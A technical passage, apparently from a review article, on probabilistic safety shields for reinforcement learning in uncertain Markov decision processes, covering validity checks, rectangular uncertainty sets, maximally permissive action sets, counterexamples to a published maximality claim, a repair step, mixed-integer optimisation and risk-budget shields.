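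Baheri and Wei looked for information missing from the state by testing whether the next state depends on the previous one, given the current state and action. The test rejected independence for none of 160 state-action pairs on a 7 × 7 grid and none of 15 in a simulated file system. When they removed the record of the agent having received confirmation from the file system's state, the test rejected independence for 4 of 7 pairs.

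Passing the test proves little, because it covers only pairs with enough data and checks only for dependence on the previous state. When the previous action was added, no pair on the grid had enough data. The largest difference measured on the grid was 0.14, which is within the range of chance variation. But using 0.14 as η over 16 steps would add more than 1 to the computed risk, so passing the test doesn't justify a small η.

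Rules that must hold forever also need bounded noise. If the modelled noise can throw the machine out of its arena at any step, whatever action it takes, the calculation gives V = 1 everywhere and an empty safe set. If the engineer has assumed too small a noise limit, the data reveal this when a next position is further from the prediction than the noise limit and the regression error together allow.

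More generally, if a finite model has V below 1 in any state over an unlimited horizon, it must also contain states where V is 0. If the worst policy and adversary had some chance of causing harm from every state, harm would eventually be certain. A positive threshold therefore permits risk only on the way to states where harm is impossible, such as the robot's dock.

With a horizon of T steps, the noise can be unbounded, because a chance ε of being pushed out of the set at each step adds at most Tε to the risk. The guarantee ends after T steps, so the operator has to count them.

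Finally, the filter must control every action the system executes, whatever the controller proposes. Baheri and Wei offer the controller only allowed actions, end the episode when it proposes a forbidden one, or refuse the proposal and ask again, with a forced stop at the fourth refusal in a row. All three methods fit the proof, as long as a refused proposal doesn't change the environment.

The condition fails if another program or a human operator can act on the system directly, or if the state changes between the check and the action. Comparing each logged action with the set of actions allowed in the state where it was executed reveals both. A subtler failure occurs when one action in the model covers calls with different effects, such as "write" for both protected and unprotected files, because its results then depend on a detail the model omits.

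A failure of any of these conditions can also show up as too many accidents. If a 5% bound holds, eight or more violations in 50 independent runs would happen in at most about one in 300 such series. But this evidence requires eight accidents and doesn't show which condition failed, so the other checks should come first.

### What a threshold above zero permits

The system can leave the safe set even when the violation probability is below 10%. Suppose an allowed action leads with probability 0.05 to a state with value 0.9, and otherwise to the dock. Its Q-value is 0.045, so it passes the threshold. In up to one run in twenty, the system then leaves the safe set, and harm follows with probability up to 90%. Such a run doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the probability at the start.

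V also limits how often this happens. Under allowed actions, the expected value of V at the next step is at most its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching a state with value v or more is therefore at most V(s)/v, where s is the starting state. In the example, the chance of reaching a state with value 0.9 is at most 0.045/0.9 = 5%, and the chance of leaving the safe set at all is at most 0.045/0.1 = 45%. An operator can watch V during a run and stop the machine when V rises, often before any harm occurs.

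Hashimoto and colleagues aim for a set in which, from each state, some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still inside after N steps, the same guarantee applies to the next N. This guarantee depends on choosing a suitable policy, whereas V bounds the risk for every policy within the allowed actions.

The guarantee covers a single run, or episode, and the risk accumulates over many. If each episode has a 5% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, with five failures on average. The 99.4% is also an upper bound when the episodes are not independent, provided each starts in a state with V at most 5%, because the 5% bound holds after every history.

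To keep the chance of any failure in 100 episodes at 5%, the risk per episode must be about 0.05%. Even if a single action carried all the risk and never failed in testing, it would need about 7,200 trials before the upper end of its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval fell that low.

The true risk may be well below the bound. Baheri and Wei certified a shield on their grid at 7.2%, while its exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. Over 100 episodes, at least one failure would be nearly certain at 7.2% per episode, compared with a chance of about 60% at 0.9%. Even the lower figure assumes a controller that does as much harm as the shield permits.

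### What the confidence level covers

A 95% confidence level means that at least 95% of the data sets one might have drawn give uncertainty sets that contain the true model. The engineer has only one data set. The bound holds in every run if the resulting uncertainty set contains the true model, but otherwise it may be wrong in every run, and running the machine more often doesn't average the error away. When twenty companies each collect their own data at this level, one of them on average may deploy a faulty shield, and all of that company's machines will have the same fault.

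With a violation probability of at most 5% and a confidence level of 95%, the chance of harm for a new data set and a single run is at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05, or 9.75%. This figure averages over data sets that give valid bounds and a few that may give no protection, so it shouldn't be used as the risk of any particular machine.

A worst-case bound holds on the true model with at least the probability that the uncertainty set contains that model, a result Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise to prove. The probability can be higher because a set that excludes the true model may still give a valid bound, for example when the true chance of a fall is below the interval. Baheri and Wei tested their confidence level by drawing 100 data sets at each of two sizes and building a new shield from each. The shield's exact worst-case risk stayed within the certified bound all 200 times, although a 95%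 level would allow about ten failures.

### Why separate uncertainty sets overstate the risk

The adversary's freedom to choose separately for each state and action is called rectangularity, because the set of possible models is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. This freedom can exaggerate the risk when several transitions depend on the same hidden quantity.

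In an example from *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023), wind may push a drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. Suppose the drone has to pass an obstacle on its left and then one on its right, in a steady wind. It hits the first with probability θ and the second with probability 0.2 − θ, and the data give an interval of 0.05 to 0.20 for each. The computed risk depends on how freely the adversary may choose the wind:

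| Adversary's choice of wind | Worst chances at the two obstacles | Computed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separately at each obstacle, within its own interval | 0.20 and 0.20 | 36.0% |
| Separately, but only values of θ that fit both intervals | 0.15 and 0.15 | 27.8% |
| The same, with the range of θ split into two halves | 0.10 and 0.15 | 23.5% |
| One θ for the whole flight | 0.05 and 0.15 | 19.3% |

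With a threshold of 20%, only the last calculation shows that the route is safe. The others are more cautious than necessary because each lets the adversary choose wind behavior that can't occur.

The second row follows *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, which describes how to turn the intervals into limits on the hidden parameters. Together, the two intervals require θ to lie between 0.05 and 0.15. Combining them also tests the assumed link between the transitions, which treating the intervals separately can't do. For example, no θ would fit both intervals if they were 0.12 to 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.20. If the link is correct, the range for θ is empty with probability at most δ, the failure probability chosen for the intervals, so an empty range is evidence against the link.

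The third row shows the higher of two results, one for each half of the range. Taking the higher one is sound because the true θ lies in one of the halves. Finer splits bring the result closer to 19.3%, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With six parameters, splitting each range into four takes 4,096 evaluations.

Separate sets don't always exaggerate the risk. If one parameter, such as how slippery the ice is, raises every risk together, its worst value is the same for every action, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing separately. Separate sets also don't exaggerate if the hidden quantity can change during a run. Grand-Clément proves, for discounted rewards, that they are equivalent to an adversary who picks new probabilities at every step after seeing the state and the action. If the wind can turn between the obstacles, the drone does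 face the 27.8%.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) also uses a drone in uncertain wind to show that worst-case reasoning can be too cautious. It still assumes rectangular sets, because robust planning is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard over a general convex set of models. His proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, uses discounted rewards but also works for violation probabilities.

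Suppose a robot leaves home and travels between ten places along one-way roads. Each move destroys it with probability 1%, and it is safe once it gets home. The adversary chooses how likely the robot is to take each road, but for every place, the probabilities of arriving there from all the places must add up to 1. This restriction links the places and limits the average trip home to ten moves.

For a given average length, the robot is most likely to be destroyed if all trips are equally long, so the risk can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, only if every trip takes exactly ten moves. This requires a route that visits every place once and returns home. Deciding whether a map has such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so deciding whether the risk reaches 9.6% is NP-hard too. Treating the places separately drops the restriction and makes the calculation easy. But if the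 robot can reach a loop of roads that avoids home, the adversary can keep it there forever, and the computed risk is 100%.

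## Whether the final set is the largest possible

A filter that permits only one careful action in each state is safe, but it leaves none of the freedom of choice that a set of allowed actions is meant to preserve. A largest set of safe policies exists when the acceptable risk is zero, but may not exist for a positive threshold p. Reed and Lahijanian claim, as a theorem, that their procedure removes no action that could be safe and therefore returns the largest set. For positive p, however, it can remove actions that would have been safe to keep.

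### When no risk is acceptable

If the system must never reach a bad state, it matters which next states are possible but not how likely they are. In an interval MDP, a next state is possible if some distribution in the uncertainty set gives it a positive probability.

The calculation deletes every action that could lead to a bad state. If this leaves a state with no actions, that state counts as bad too. The calculation repeats these steps until nothing changes.

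The running example in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), a car approaching a wall, shows why the deletions have to spread backwards. In a simplified version, the driver can change the speed by at most 1 at each step, and the car then moves as many metres as its new speed. A car touching the wall at speed 2 must move at least one more metre, so every action causes a crash and all of the state's actions are deleted. A car at speed 3, two metres from the wall, can avoid an immediate crash only by braking to speed 2, which takes it to that state. All its actions are therefore deleted too. A car at speed 3 that is three metres from the wall can still stop in time.

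The final set is the largest possible, whatever the order of the deletions. Call a set of states closed if it contains no bad state and each of its states has an action that is certain to keep the system inside the set. The union of two closed sets is closed, so there is a largest closed set, W. The calculation never deletes an action that is certain to keep the system in W, because the first such deletion would require a state in W that was bad or had already lost all its actions. W has no bad states, and until that deletion each of its states still has an action that is certain to keep the system in W. The states that still have actions at the end therefore include all of W, and they form a closed set, so they are exactly W. W is the greatest fixed point of the operation that discards bad states and states with no action that is certain to stay inside the set.

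The remaining actions in W allow every safe policy, including those that use memory or randomise. If a policy starts in W and has no chance of reaching a bad state, whatever the adversary does, then the states it could visit form a closed set. They therefore all lie in W, and every action the policy could take keeps the system there. Conversely, a policy that uses only the remaining actions never leaves W. Cano and colleagues call such a set of choices maximally permissive, because it includes every strategy that wins against the environment.

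Their algorithm finds it by keeping a list of states that have no actions left. It takes a state from the list, deletes the actions that could lead to that state, and adds any state that has lost its last action. Each state enters the list at most once, so the algorithm follows each transition backwards at most once. The total time is proportional to the number of transitions, which is at most |S|²|A| for |S| states and |A| actions.

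Reed and Lahijanian's procedure reaches the same set if it keeps exactly the actions whose Q-value is zero. The published test would delete every action at p = 0, because no Q-value is below zero. Suppose an action that keeps the system in W were the first such action to get a positive Q-value. Any path from there to harm must at some point use an action that can leave W. That later action is closer to harm, so its Q-value became positive in an earlier pass and the procedure has already deleted it, which rules out the path. The only practical difficulty is the stopping tolerance, which can end a run before a tiny probability has spread backwards. The list-based algorithm doesn't have this problem because it ignores the sizes of the probabilities.

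The largest set matters for performance as well as freedom. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study a filter that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of W. They prove that a learning controller can train behind this filter without any information about the safety rule. If the controller becomes nearly optimal in the filtered environment, it is equally close to the best safe policy when it runs with the same filter. The proof assumes that the filter blocks no safe policy, because it might otherwise block the best one.

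On the icy floor, however, every action has some chance of ending in the hole, so W contains only the dock and the robot is not allowed to leave it.

### Two actions that are safe only separately

A positive threshold brings back the difficulty from the earlier example of four risky steps, in which acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one. Let p be 0.5, and take an invented example with two states:

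- In state x, action a leads to harm with probability 0.3 and to state y with probability 0.7. Action b ends safely.
- In state y, action c leads to harm with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends safely. Action d ends safely.

The actions b and d carry no risk, so the only question is whether to allow a and c as well.

| Allowed in x | Allowed in y | Worst case from x | Worst case from y |
|---|---|---|---|
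| b | d | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | d | 0.30 | 0 |
| b | c, d | 0 | 0.40 |
| a, b | c, d | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Allowing a without c is safe, and so is allowing c without a. If both are allowed, a controller that starts in x can take a and then c, which causes harm with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. A largest safe set would have to contain the sets in the second and third rows of the table, and therefore the set in the fourth row, which is unsafe. So there is no largest safe set, only two safe sets to which nothing can be added without making them unsafe.

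The procedure returns the third row. In the first pass, a scores 0.3 and c scores 0.4, so it keeps both. In the second pass, a scores 0.58, so it deletes a. But a is safe as long as the controller takes d in y, so the claim that the procedure never deletes a potentially safe action is false even in this small model.

Reed and Lahijanian argue that the values only rise, and that the procedure removes an action as soon as its value reaches the threshold. This is true within one run, while the allowed-action sets stay the same. But removing an action elsewhere can lower the risk of this one, which is why the procedure resets the values. A score of 0.58 shows only that a is too dangerous alongside the actions allowed at that moment, not that it would be too dangerous alongside a smaller set.

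Researchers have long known that locally safe actions can conflict. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, give an example with two choices that are each safe without the other but together lead to a bad state with probability 0.36, above the limit of 0.3.

To get around the problem, they also considered storing the conflicts themselves, by listing every minimal combination of actions that breaks the limit and permitting any fixed policy that avoids all of them. The list can be far too long. In their proof, a system moves along a chain of n states towards harm. In each state, one action moves it forward with certainty, while the other moves it forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the run safely. With the limit set at 0.5^(n/2+1), a policy breaks it by using the certain action in any n/2 of the states. Each set of n/2 states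 therefore gives a minimal conflict, so a chain of 20 states has 184,756 of them and a chain of 40 has more than 137 billion.

Whether to keep a or c is a matter of preference, but the procedure keeps c only because the risk of a includes the risk of c, so a crosses the threshold first. Suppose twenty states each have an action like a that leads to y. The procedure deletes all twenty actions and keeps c, although deleting c alone would have been enough. Nothing can be added to the resulting set, but it is a poor choice for most purposes.

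Part of Reed and Lahijanian's claim holds for every positive threshold p. The procedure never deletes an action that is certain to keep the system in W, the set from the zero-risk calculation. All values in W start at 0, which is below p. The Q-value of such an action is an average of values in W, so it is also below p and the action passes the test. Every state in W therefore has a passing action, and its next value is the largest Q-value among the actions that passed, which is also below p. The same argument applies in every pass and after every reset, so the procedure can wrongly delete only actions that have some chance of taking the system out of W.

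### When the procedure removes both

In the example above, the procedure at least ended with a set to which nothing could be added, but a small change to the example makes even this false. Suppose c still leads to harm with probability 0.4, but with probability 0.6 it leads to a state z, whose only action fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends safely. Then c has a total risk of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so it is too dangerous in any case.

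| Pass | V(x), V(y), V(z) at the start | Q-value of a | Q-value of c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | both pass |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.58 | deletes both, resets the values |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | – | – | V(z) becomes 0.30 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.30 | – | – | nothing changes, so the run ends |

The final set allows only b in x and only d in y. But a is safe once c is deleted, because its risk is then only 0.3. The procedure deleted a because of the risk from c, which it deleted in the same pass, and it never restores a deleted action.

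Deleting one action at a time wouldn't solve this. Suppose z first moves with certainty to another state, and only that state has the 0.3 chance of failure. The risk beyond z then takes one more pass to affect c's score. In the second pass, a scores 0.58 while c still scores 0.4, so the procedure deletes a alone. It deletes c only in the next run, once c's score includes the extra risk. Postponing all tests until the values settle doesn't help either, because both actions then fail together.

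The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Reed and Lahijanian's robot could keep travelling between the reward zone and the charging station under their shield, and they took this as evidence that the shield contains the maximal set of safe policies. The robot's success shows only that enough actions remained for that task. In the example with z, a controller rewarded for taking b would also do perfectly well, but one rewarded for taking a would get nothing.

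### Trying the removed actions again

A simple extra step after the procedure finishes fixes this fault. It keeps the safe set S and the fallback actions outside S fixed, and tests the removed actions in the states of S one at a time. For each one, it adds the action back, recomputes the worst-case values, and keeps the action if every state in S still has a value below p. Otherwise it removes the action again.

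In the example with z, adding a raises V(x) from 0 to 0.3, so a stays. Adding c would raise V(y) to 0.58, so c stays out. The result allows a and b in x, and d in y.

One pass over the removed actions is enough, because adding actions can never lower a worst-case value. Suppose the repair rejected an action r because adding it to the set allowed at that time raised the worst-case value of some state in S to p or above. The final set contains that earlier set, so adding r to the final set would also raise that state's value to p or above. Adding several rejected actions together would fail for the same reason. The repaired set is therefore inclusion-maximal for the given S and fallback actions, meaning that no set that strictly contains it is safe.

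Each removed action needs at most one robust evaluation, so there are at most |X|(|U| − 1) of them for |X| states and |U| actions. With linear programming, the whole repair takes polynomial time. On a large model, though, a million evaluations at one second each would take more than eleven days. Comparing the action's Q-value under the current values V with two numbers avoids many of them:

- If the Q-value is p or more, reject the action. Adding it would raise its own state to at least p.
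- If the Q-value is no higher than V(s), where s is the action's state, accept it. The current values pass the one-sweep check for the larger set, so they remain valid upper bounds.
- If it lies between V(s) and p, recompute the values. Adding the action raises V(s), and this may push an earlier state over the threshold.

Adding actions, unlike deleting them, can only raise the values, so the recomputation can start from the current values. An action can be accepted only if the evaluation produces upper bounds below p.

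The first of these comparisons is also a quick test of the original procedure's output. If every removed action in S has a Q-value of at least p under the final values, nothing can be added and the repair is unnecessary. In the example without z, the final V(y) is 0.4, so a has a Q-value of 0.58 and the set is already inclusion-maximal. With z, the final V(y) is 0 and a has a Q-value of 0.3, so a needs a proper evaluation.

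The faulty fallback described earlier can push a state out of the safe set, and adding actions isn't enough to bring it back. If b in the example containing z is replaced by an action e that leads through two further states to harm with probability 0.9, the procedure deletes a and later keeps e as the fallback. This leaves x outside the safe set, although a would give a risk of only 0.3. Allowing a as well as e wouldn't lower the worst-case risk. The repair should therefore be applied after the corrected version of the procedure, which replaces e with a.

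The order in which the repair tries the actions determines which inclusion-maximal set it reaches. In the example without z, if the repair starts from b and d alone, it reaches the set with a if it tries a first and the set with c if it tries c first. An engineer can therefore favor certain actions by starting from a smaller safe set and adding actions in order of their usefulness to the controller. Starting from the procedure's output would not allow this choice in the example, because c has already displaced a.

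Heck and colleagues build filters this way for models with known probabilities. They start from a filter that permits only the actions with the lowest achievable risk, then add choices from a log one at a time, checking the worst case after each. They call a safe filter saturated if admitting any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that the constructed filter agrees with some saturated filter on every choice tried. This holds for the same reason that one pass is enough here. They also warn that adding less useful choices early can keep out better ones later.

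### Why no filter can admit every safe policy

A filter that records the past could resolve the conflict between a and c by permitting a in x and blocking c only after a, so that a system starting in y could still take c. It would then admit every safe policy that doesn't randomise. Memory isn't enough in general, however. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no safe filter admits every safe policy unchanged.

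The proof for a threshold of 0.5 uses only a start state, two rooms, a harmful end state and a safe end state. The system moves from the start to the left or right room with probability 1/2 each. In each room, the controller can choose between an action that always causes harm and one that is always safe. The threshold allows a risk of exactly 0.5, so the controller may choose the harmful action in one room provided it chooses the safe action in the other.

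Suppose the controller is in the left room and proposes the harmful action. The filter has a record of the past and the proposal, but no information about what the controller would have done in the right room. There are two cases:

- The filter blocks the action. It has then interfered with a controller that would have been careful in the right room, whose total risk is 0.5 and therefore acceptable.
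- The filter lets the action through. It must then block the harmful action in the right room, because otherwise a controller that is reckless in both rooms causes harm with certainty. But this interferes with a controller that is reckless only in the right room, which is also acceptable.

Either way, the filter blocks a safe policy or admits an unsafe one. More memory doesn't help, because the missing information is about a branch that the run never visited. Randomising doesn't help either. Heck and colleagues describe a family of filters that divide the permitted risk between the rooms. For any q between 0 and 1, the filter permits the harmful action with probability up to q on the left and up to 1 − q on the right. The total risk is at most q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5. Each of these filters is saturated, so there are infinitely many maximal filters and no largest one.

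For other thresholds, they add fixed chances of going straight to harm or safety before the same choice. Let ν be the threshold and let δ be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. From the start, the system goes to harm with probability ν − δ, to each room with probability δ, and to the safe end otherwise. Being reckless in one room gives a total risk of exactly ν, and being reckless in both gives ν + δ. With ν = 0.1, these risks are 0.10 and 0.15.

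Reed and Lahijanian require the risk to stay strictly below the threshold, which changes only the numbers in the example. With p = 0.5, suppose the system reaches each room with probability 0.4 and the safe end with probability 0.2. Being reckless in one room gives a risk of 0.4, which is below the threshold, but being reckless in both gives 0.8, which is above it. Exact probabilities are intervals with equal upper and lower bounds, so the impossibility also applies to interval MDPs.

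The theorem excludes a threshold of zero because the filter doesn't need the missing information in that case. If no risk is acceptable, harm in the left room is forbidden whatever the controller would do in the right room. Heck and colleagues confirm that the classical shield, which permits only actions that keep the minimum risk at zero, is then safe and allows every safe policy. With a threshold of 1, every policy is acceptable, so the filter has no reason to block any action.

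The proof also shows why a filter shouldn't add actions in the middle of a run. Suppose a filter starts with only the safe actions and adds a proposed action immediately if the enlarged filter would still be safe. In a run that enters the left room, it adds the harmful action there, because adding only that action gives a risk of 0.5. In a run that enters the right room, it adds the harmful action there for the same reason. A controller that proposes the harmful action in both rooms therefore causes harm in every run, even though each enlarged filter is safe by itself. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the filter only between runs. Once the filter has added the harmful action on the left, it blocks the one on the right in every later run.

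Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield for robust MDPs is sound and admits every safe policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their controller gives the shield information that a filter in Heck and colleagues' framework lacks. At each step, the controller must also state how much risk it wants to reserve for each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these amounts must stay within the current limit. In the model with two rooms, the controller has to divide the risk at the start, before anyone knows which room comes next. It can reserve 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. Because the controller must make this additional decision, the method doesn't suit a controller that can only propose actions.

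### Two readings of the procedure

Later authors disagree about what the procedure achieves. Huynh and colleagues describe its result as "inclusion-maximal with respect to the safety bound". This is weaker than Reed and Lahijanian's claim, since there can be several inclusion-maximal sets, but it is also false in the example with z. Huynh and colleagues' claim is true after the repair, for a fixed safe set and fixed fallback actions.

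Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the more accurate verdict, "sound but overly conservative", although they offer no example and wrongly say that the procedure "iteratively expands" the allowed actions. It starts with all actions and removes some. The shields are sound if the final values are exact or upper bounds. They are conservative for two separate reasons. First, the procedure can delete actions prematurely, which the repair corrects. Second, a fixed list of actions for each state cannot permit c after one history and forbid it after another, and re-adding actions does not change that.

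Huynh and colleagues use a different standard for their own method. They state the problem as finding a set for which no strictly larger safe set exists, and then maximise the total number of allowed actions over all states. A set with the highest count is always inclusion-maximal, but an inclusion-maximal set may not have the highest count. In the example with twenty upstream states, maximising the count would favour the twenty actions over c.

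The count can also mislead because it includes actions in states that the system never reaches. In the example with a and c, the two inclusion-maximal sets both allow three actions. If the system starts in x, the set with c allows only b, because the system can't get to y without a, while the set with a allows both a and b there. Huynh and colleagues impose their safety requirement only at the initial state, so an engineer who uses the count should first discard the states that can't be reached from it.

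## Methods that keep more actions

After the repair, adding any other action to the set would be unsafe, but the set may still be too small for the controller to do its job. To find out why, the engineer can rerun the procedure with every interval shrunk to the observed frequency, using the result only for diagnosis. If the set grows a lot, the wide intervals were keeping actions out, and better statistics or more data will restore some of them. If it stays small, even exact knowledge of the probabilities would not bring back the missing actions. The engineer then has to choose better among conflicting actions or make the filter's decisions depend on the history of the run.

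### Choosing the largest set by optimisation

The procedure removes actions in the order in which their Q-values cross the threshold, whatever the effect on other actions. Huynh and colleagues put all the choices into a single optimisation problem instead. It is a mixed-integer linear program, which means that its constraints are linear and some of its variables can only be 0 or 1. The on/off variable k(s,a) is 1 if the set keeps action a in state s, and U(s) is an upper value for the risk in s. To keep the violation probability from the starting state s₀ at or below p, the program solves

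$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ & \sum_{s,a} k(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_a k(s,a)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad U(s_0)\le p, \qquad U(s)=1 \ \text{ for unsafe } s,\\
& U(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,U(s') - M\,(1-k(s,a)) \ \text{ for all other } s, \text{ every } a \text{ and every corner } P \text{ of } \mathcal P(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

When k(s,a) is 1, the last line is the one-sweep check from earlier sections, so U is a valid bound on the risk of the actions the set keeps. When k(s,a) is 0, the constant M makes the line hold automatically. M = 1 is large enough because every value lies between 0 and 1. A much larger M is dangerous because solvers accept a number such as 0.99999 as equal to 1, and with M = 10,000 that tolerance loosens the constraint by 0.1. Evaluating the finished set separately guards against such errors.

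In the example of the robot with a fast and a medium action, the requirement is to reach a goal with at least a given probability, so the inequalities point the other way. The fast action succeeds with probability 0.78 ± ε. The medium action is safer but has to succeed twice, once from the start and once from a halfway state. The program has three on/off variables, one each for fast at the start, medium at the start and medium halfway. With ε = 0.1, the fast action guarantees 0.68, while the medium route guarantees between 0.60 and 0.65. If the requirement is 0.65, the program has to switch off medium at the start and keeps the other two actions. If the requirement is 0.6, it can keep all three.

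Goal-reaching requirements need a precaution that the published program lacks. Suppose a robot can wait or go to the goal, and the set keeps both actions. The constraint for waiting only requires the robot's value to be no larger than itself, so the program can set the value to 1 even though a robot that always waits never reaches the goal. Limits on a violation probability do not have this problem, because any upper values that pass the check are valid.

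### Avoiding the list of corners

The program needs one constraint for every corner of every uncertainty set, and a set can have millions of corners. Huynh and colleagues remove the list with linear programming duality. For a given state and action, take any number λ and any nonnegative numbers g(s′) and h(s′) such that

$$\lambda + g(s') - h(s')\ \ge\ U(s') \ \text{ for every next state } s'.$$

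For every distribution P within the intervals,

$$\sum_{s'}P(s')U(s')\ \le\ \lambda+\sum_{s'}P(s')g(s')-\sum_{s'}P(s')h(s')\ \le\ \lambda+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')g(s')-\sum_{s'}\check P(s')h(s').$$

The right-hand side is thus an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve, and by duality the best choice of λ, g and h makes it exact. In the earlier example with next-state values of 1, 0.4 and 0, the best choice is λ = 0.4, with g = 0.6 for the riskiest state, h = 0.4 for the safest and zeros elsewhere. The bound is then 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36, the worst case that the sorting rule found. The program can therefore treat λ, g and h as extra variables and require U(s) to be at least this bound, minus M(1 − k(s,a)). This takes one constraint per next state plus one more.

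An implementation for a violation probability should use the inequalities above, because the conversion printed in the paper reverses the constraint on U(s) but keeps λ − g + h ≤ U(s′) from the goal-reaching version. With the printed conversion, setting λ, g and h to zero satisfies every constraint, so the program can keep every action, however dangerous.

Huynh and colleagues solved both versions on a laptop. The "spare actions" in the table are those beyond one per state, the only ones the program could switch off.

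| Benchmark | States | Spare actions | Time with corners | Time with duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, up to 10 next states | 328 | 656 | 4.3 s | 7.7 s |
| Aircraft, up to 14 next states | 640 | 992 | 145 s | 4.3 s |
| Vehicle, small grid | 279 | 448 | 0.6 s | 5.3 s |
| Vehicle, larger grid | 567 | 976 | 43 min | 67 min |
| Obstacles | 113,036 | 88 | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 4,006 | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

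Duality helps when actions have many possible next states. In the larger aircraft model, it cut the number of constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000. Choosing the actions is still NP-hard, though, and doubling the vehicle model increased the running time from less than a second to most of an hour. The obstacle model has 113,036 states, but almost all of them have only one action, so there was very little to decide. Reed and Lahijanian's largest model has about 1.75 million spare actions, and these results give no evidence that the program could handle it.

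The optimisation suits models with up to a few thousand spare actions, when the controller needs a plain list of actions per state and the calculation can run overnight. To make it more practical, the engineer can start the solver from the procedure's output and stop it when time runs out. Every later solution is also safe and keeps at least as many actions. If the limit p applies to every state in the safe set, the engineer can also remove in advance any action whose risk reaches p even with the most careful behaviour afterwards.

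On every benchmark, the two versions kept the same total share of actions, but they often differed in how many they kept in states where the controller has a real choice. The objective therefore needs some thought, and weights in its sum can favour the actions that matter for the task. Huynh and colleagues did not compare their program with Reed and Lahijanian's procedure, so their results do not show how many more actions the optimisation keeps.

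### A budget of risk that travels with the run

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds to the current state the violation probability still allowed for the rest of the run, so that which actions the filter permits depends on the run's history. The method assumes known probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended it to uncertainty sets in 2026.

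Let r be the remaining budget, which starts at p. Let β(s) be the risk of the ordinary robust plan, the lowest worst-case risk that any behaviour can achieve from s. In state s, the controller proposes a probability ρ(a) for each action, and for each action a new budget v_a(s′) for every possible next state. The filter accepts the proposal if

$$\sum_a \rho(a)\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v_a(s')\ \le\ r, \qquad v_a(s')\ge\beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

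When the system reaches s′, the budget becomes v_a(s′). An unsafe state always requires a full budget of 1, because β is 1 there.

The worst-case average of the next budgets never exceeds the current one, so by the same induction as before, the risk from any point in the run is at most the budget at that point. The controller always has an allowed action, because a budget of at least β(s) is enough to follow the robust plan. Conversely, for any policy whose worst-case risk is at most p, setting each new budget to the policy's own worst-case risk from that history onwards satisfies the condition at every step. The filter therefore admits exactly the safe policies, including those that randomise or use memory. The impossibility theorem rules this out only for filters that receive no budgets.

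The theorem assumes that β is exact. If β is too high by up to e, the loss in total reward is at most 2Bε, where B bounds the size of the total reward and ε = e/(e + p − β(s₀)). With p − β(s₀) = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives ε ≈ 0.09, so the bound on the loss is about 0.18B. An error of one in a million makes the loss negligible, so it is worth computing β to high precision.

In the example with a and c, the threshold is 0.5 and a run starts in x. Action a has a 0.3 risk of immediate harm, so the budget v at y must satisfy 0.3 + 0.7v ≤ 0.5, which means v is at most 0.286. Action c has a risk of 0.4, so the controller may play c with probability up to 0.286/0.4 = 0.71 and must otherwise play d. At that limit, the total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71 × 0.4, or 0.5. If a run starts in y, the controller has the full budget of 0.5 and may play c every time.

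A controller that outputs a single action, without probabilities, cannot use the 0.71 directly. When it outputs c, the filter can allow c with probability 0.71 and substitute d otherwise.

### Who divides the budget

Choosing a budget for every next state is hard for a learning controller, so in their experiments Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a fixed rule. It adds the same margin m to β(s′) for every next state, capped at 1, and uses the largest m that satisfies the condition. The rule works with any controller, but it gives up part of the guarantee. For example, an action might lead to the dock with probability 0.9 and to a risky corridor with probability 0.1, with a budget of 0.05 and no unavoidable risk in either place. Equal margins leave a budget of 0.05 in the corridor, but it could have had 0.5 because no budget is needed at the dock.

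Equal margins can block an action that the pruned set permits. Combining the two methods fixes this. Let V be the worst-case values of the pruned set, with the corrected fallback actions. When the controller proposes an action, the filter first tries budgets of the form V(s′) + m. If the action would exceed the current budget even with m = 0, the filter tries β(s′) + m, and if that fails too, it runs the robust plan. A controller that stays within the pruned set always has a budget of at least V, so the filter never blocks it. Other controllers can also take some actions outside the pruned set. In the example, the pruned set keeps b in x and both c and d in y, and the combined filter also permits a, followed by c up to 71% of the time.

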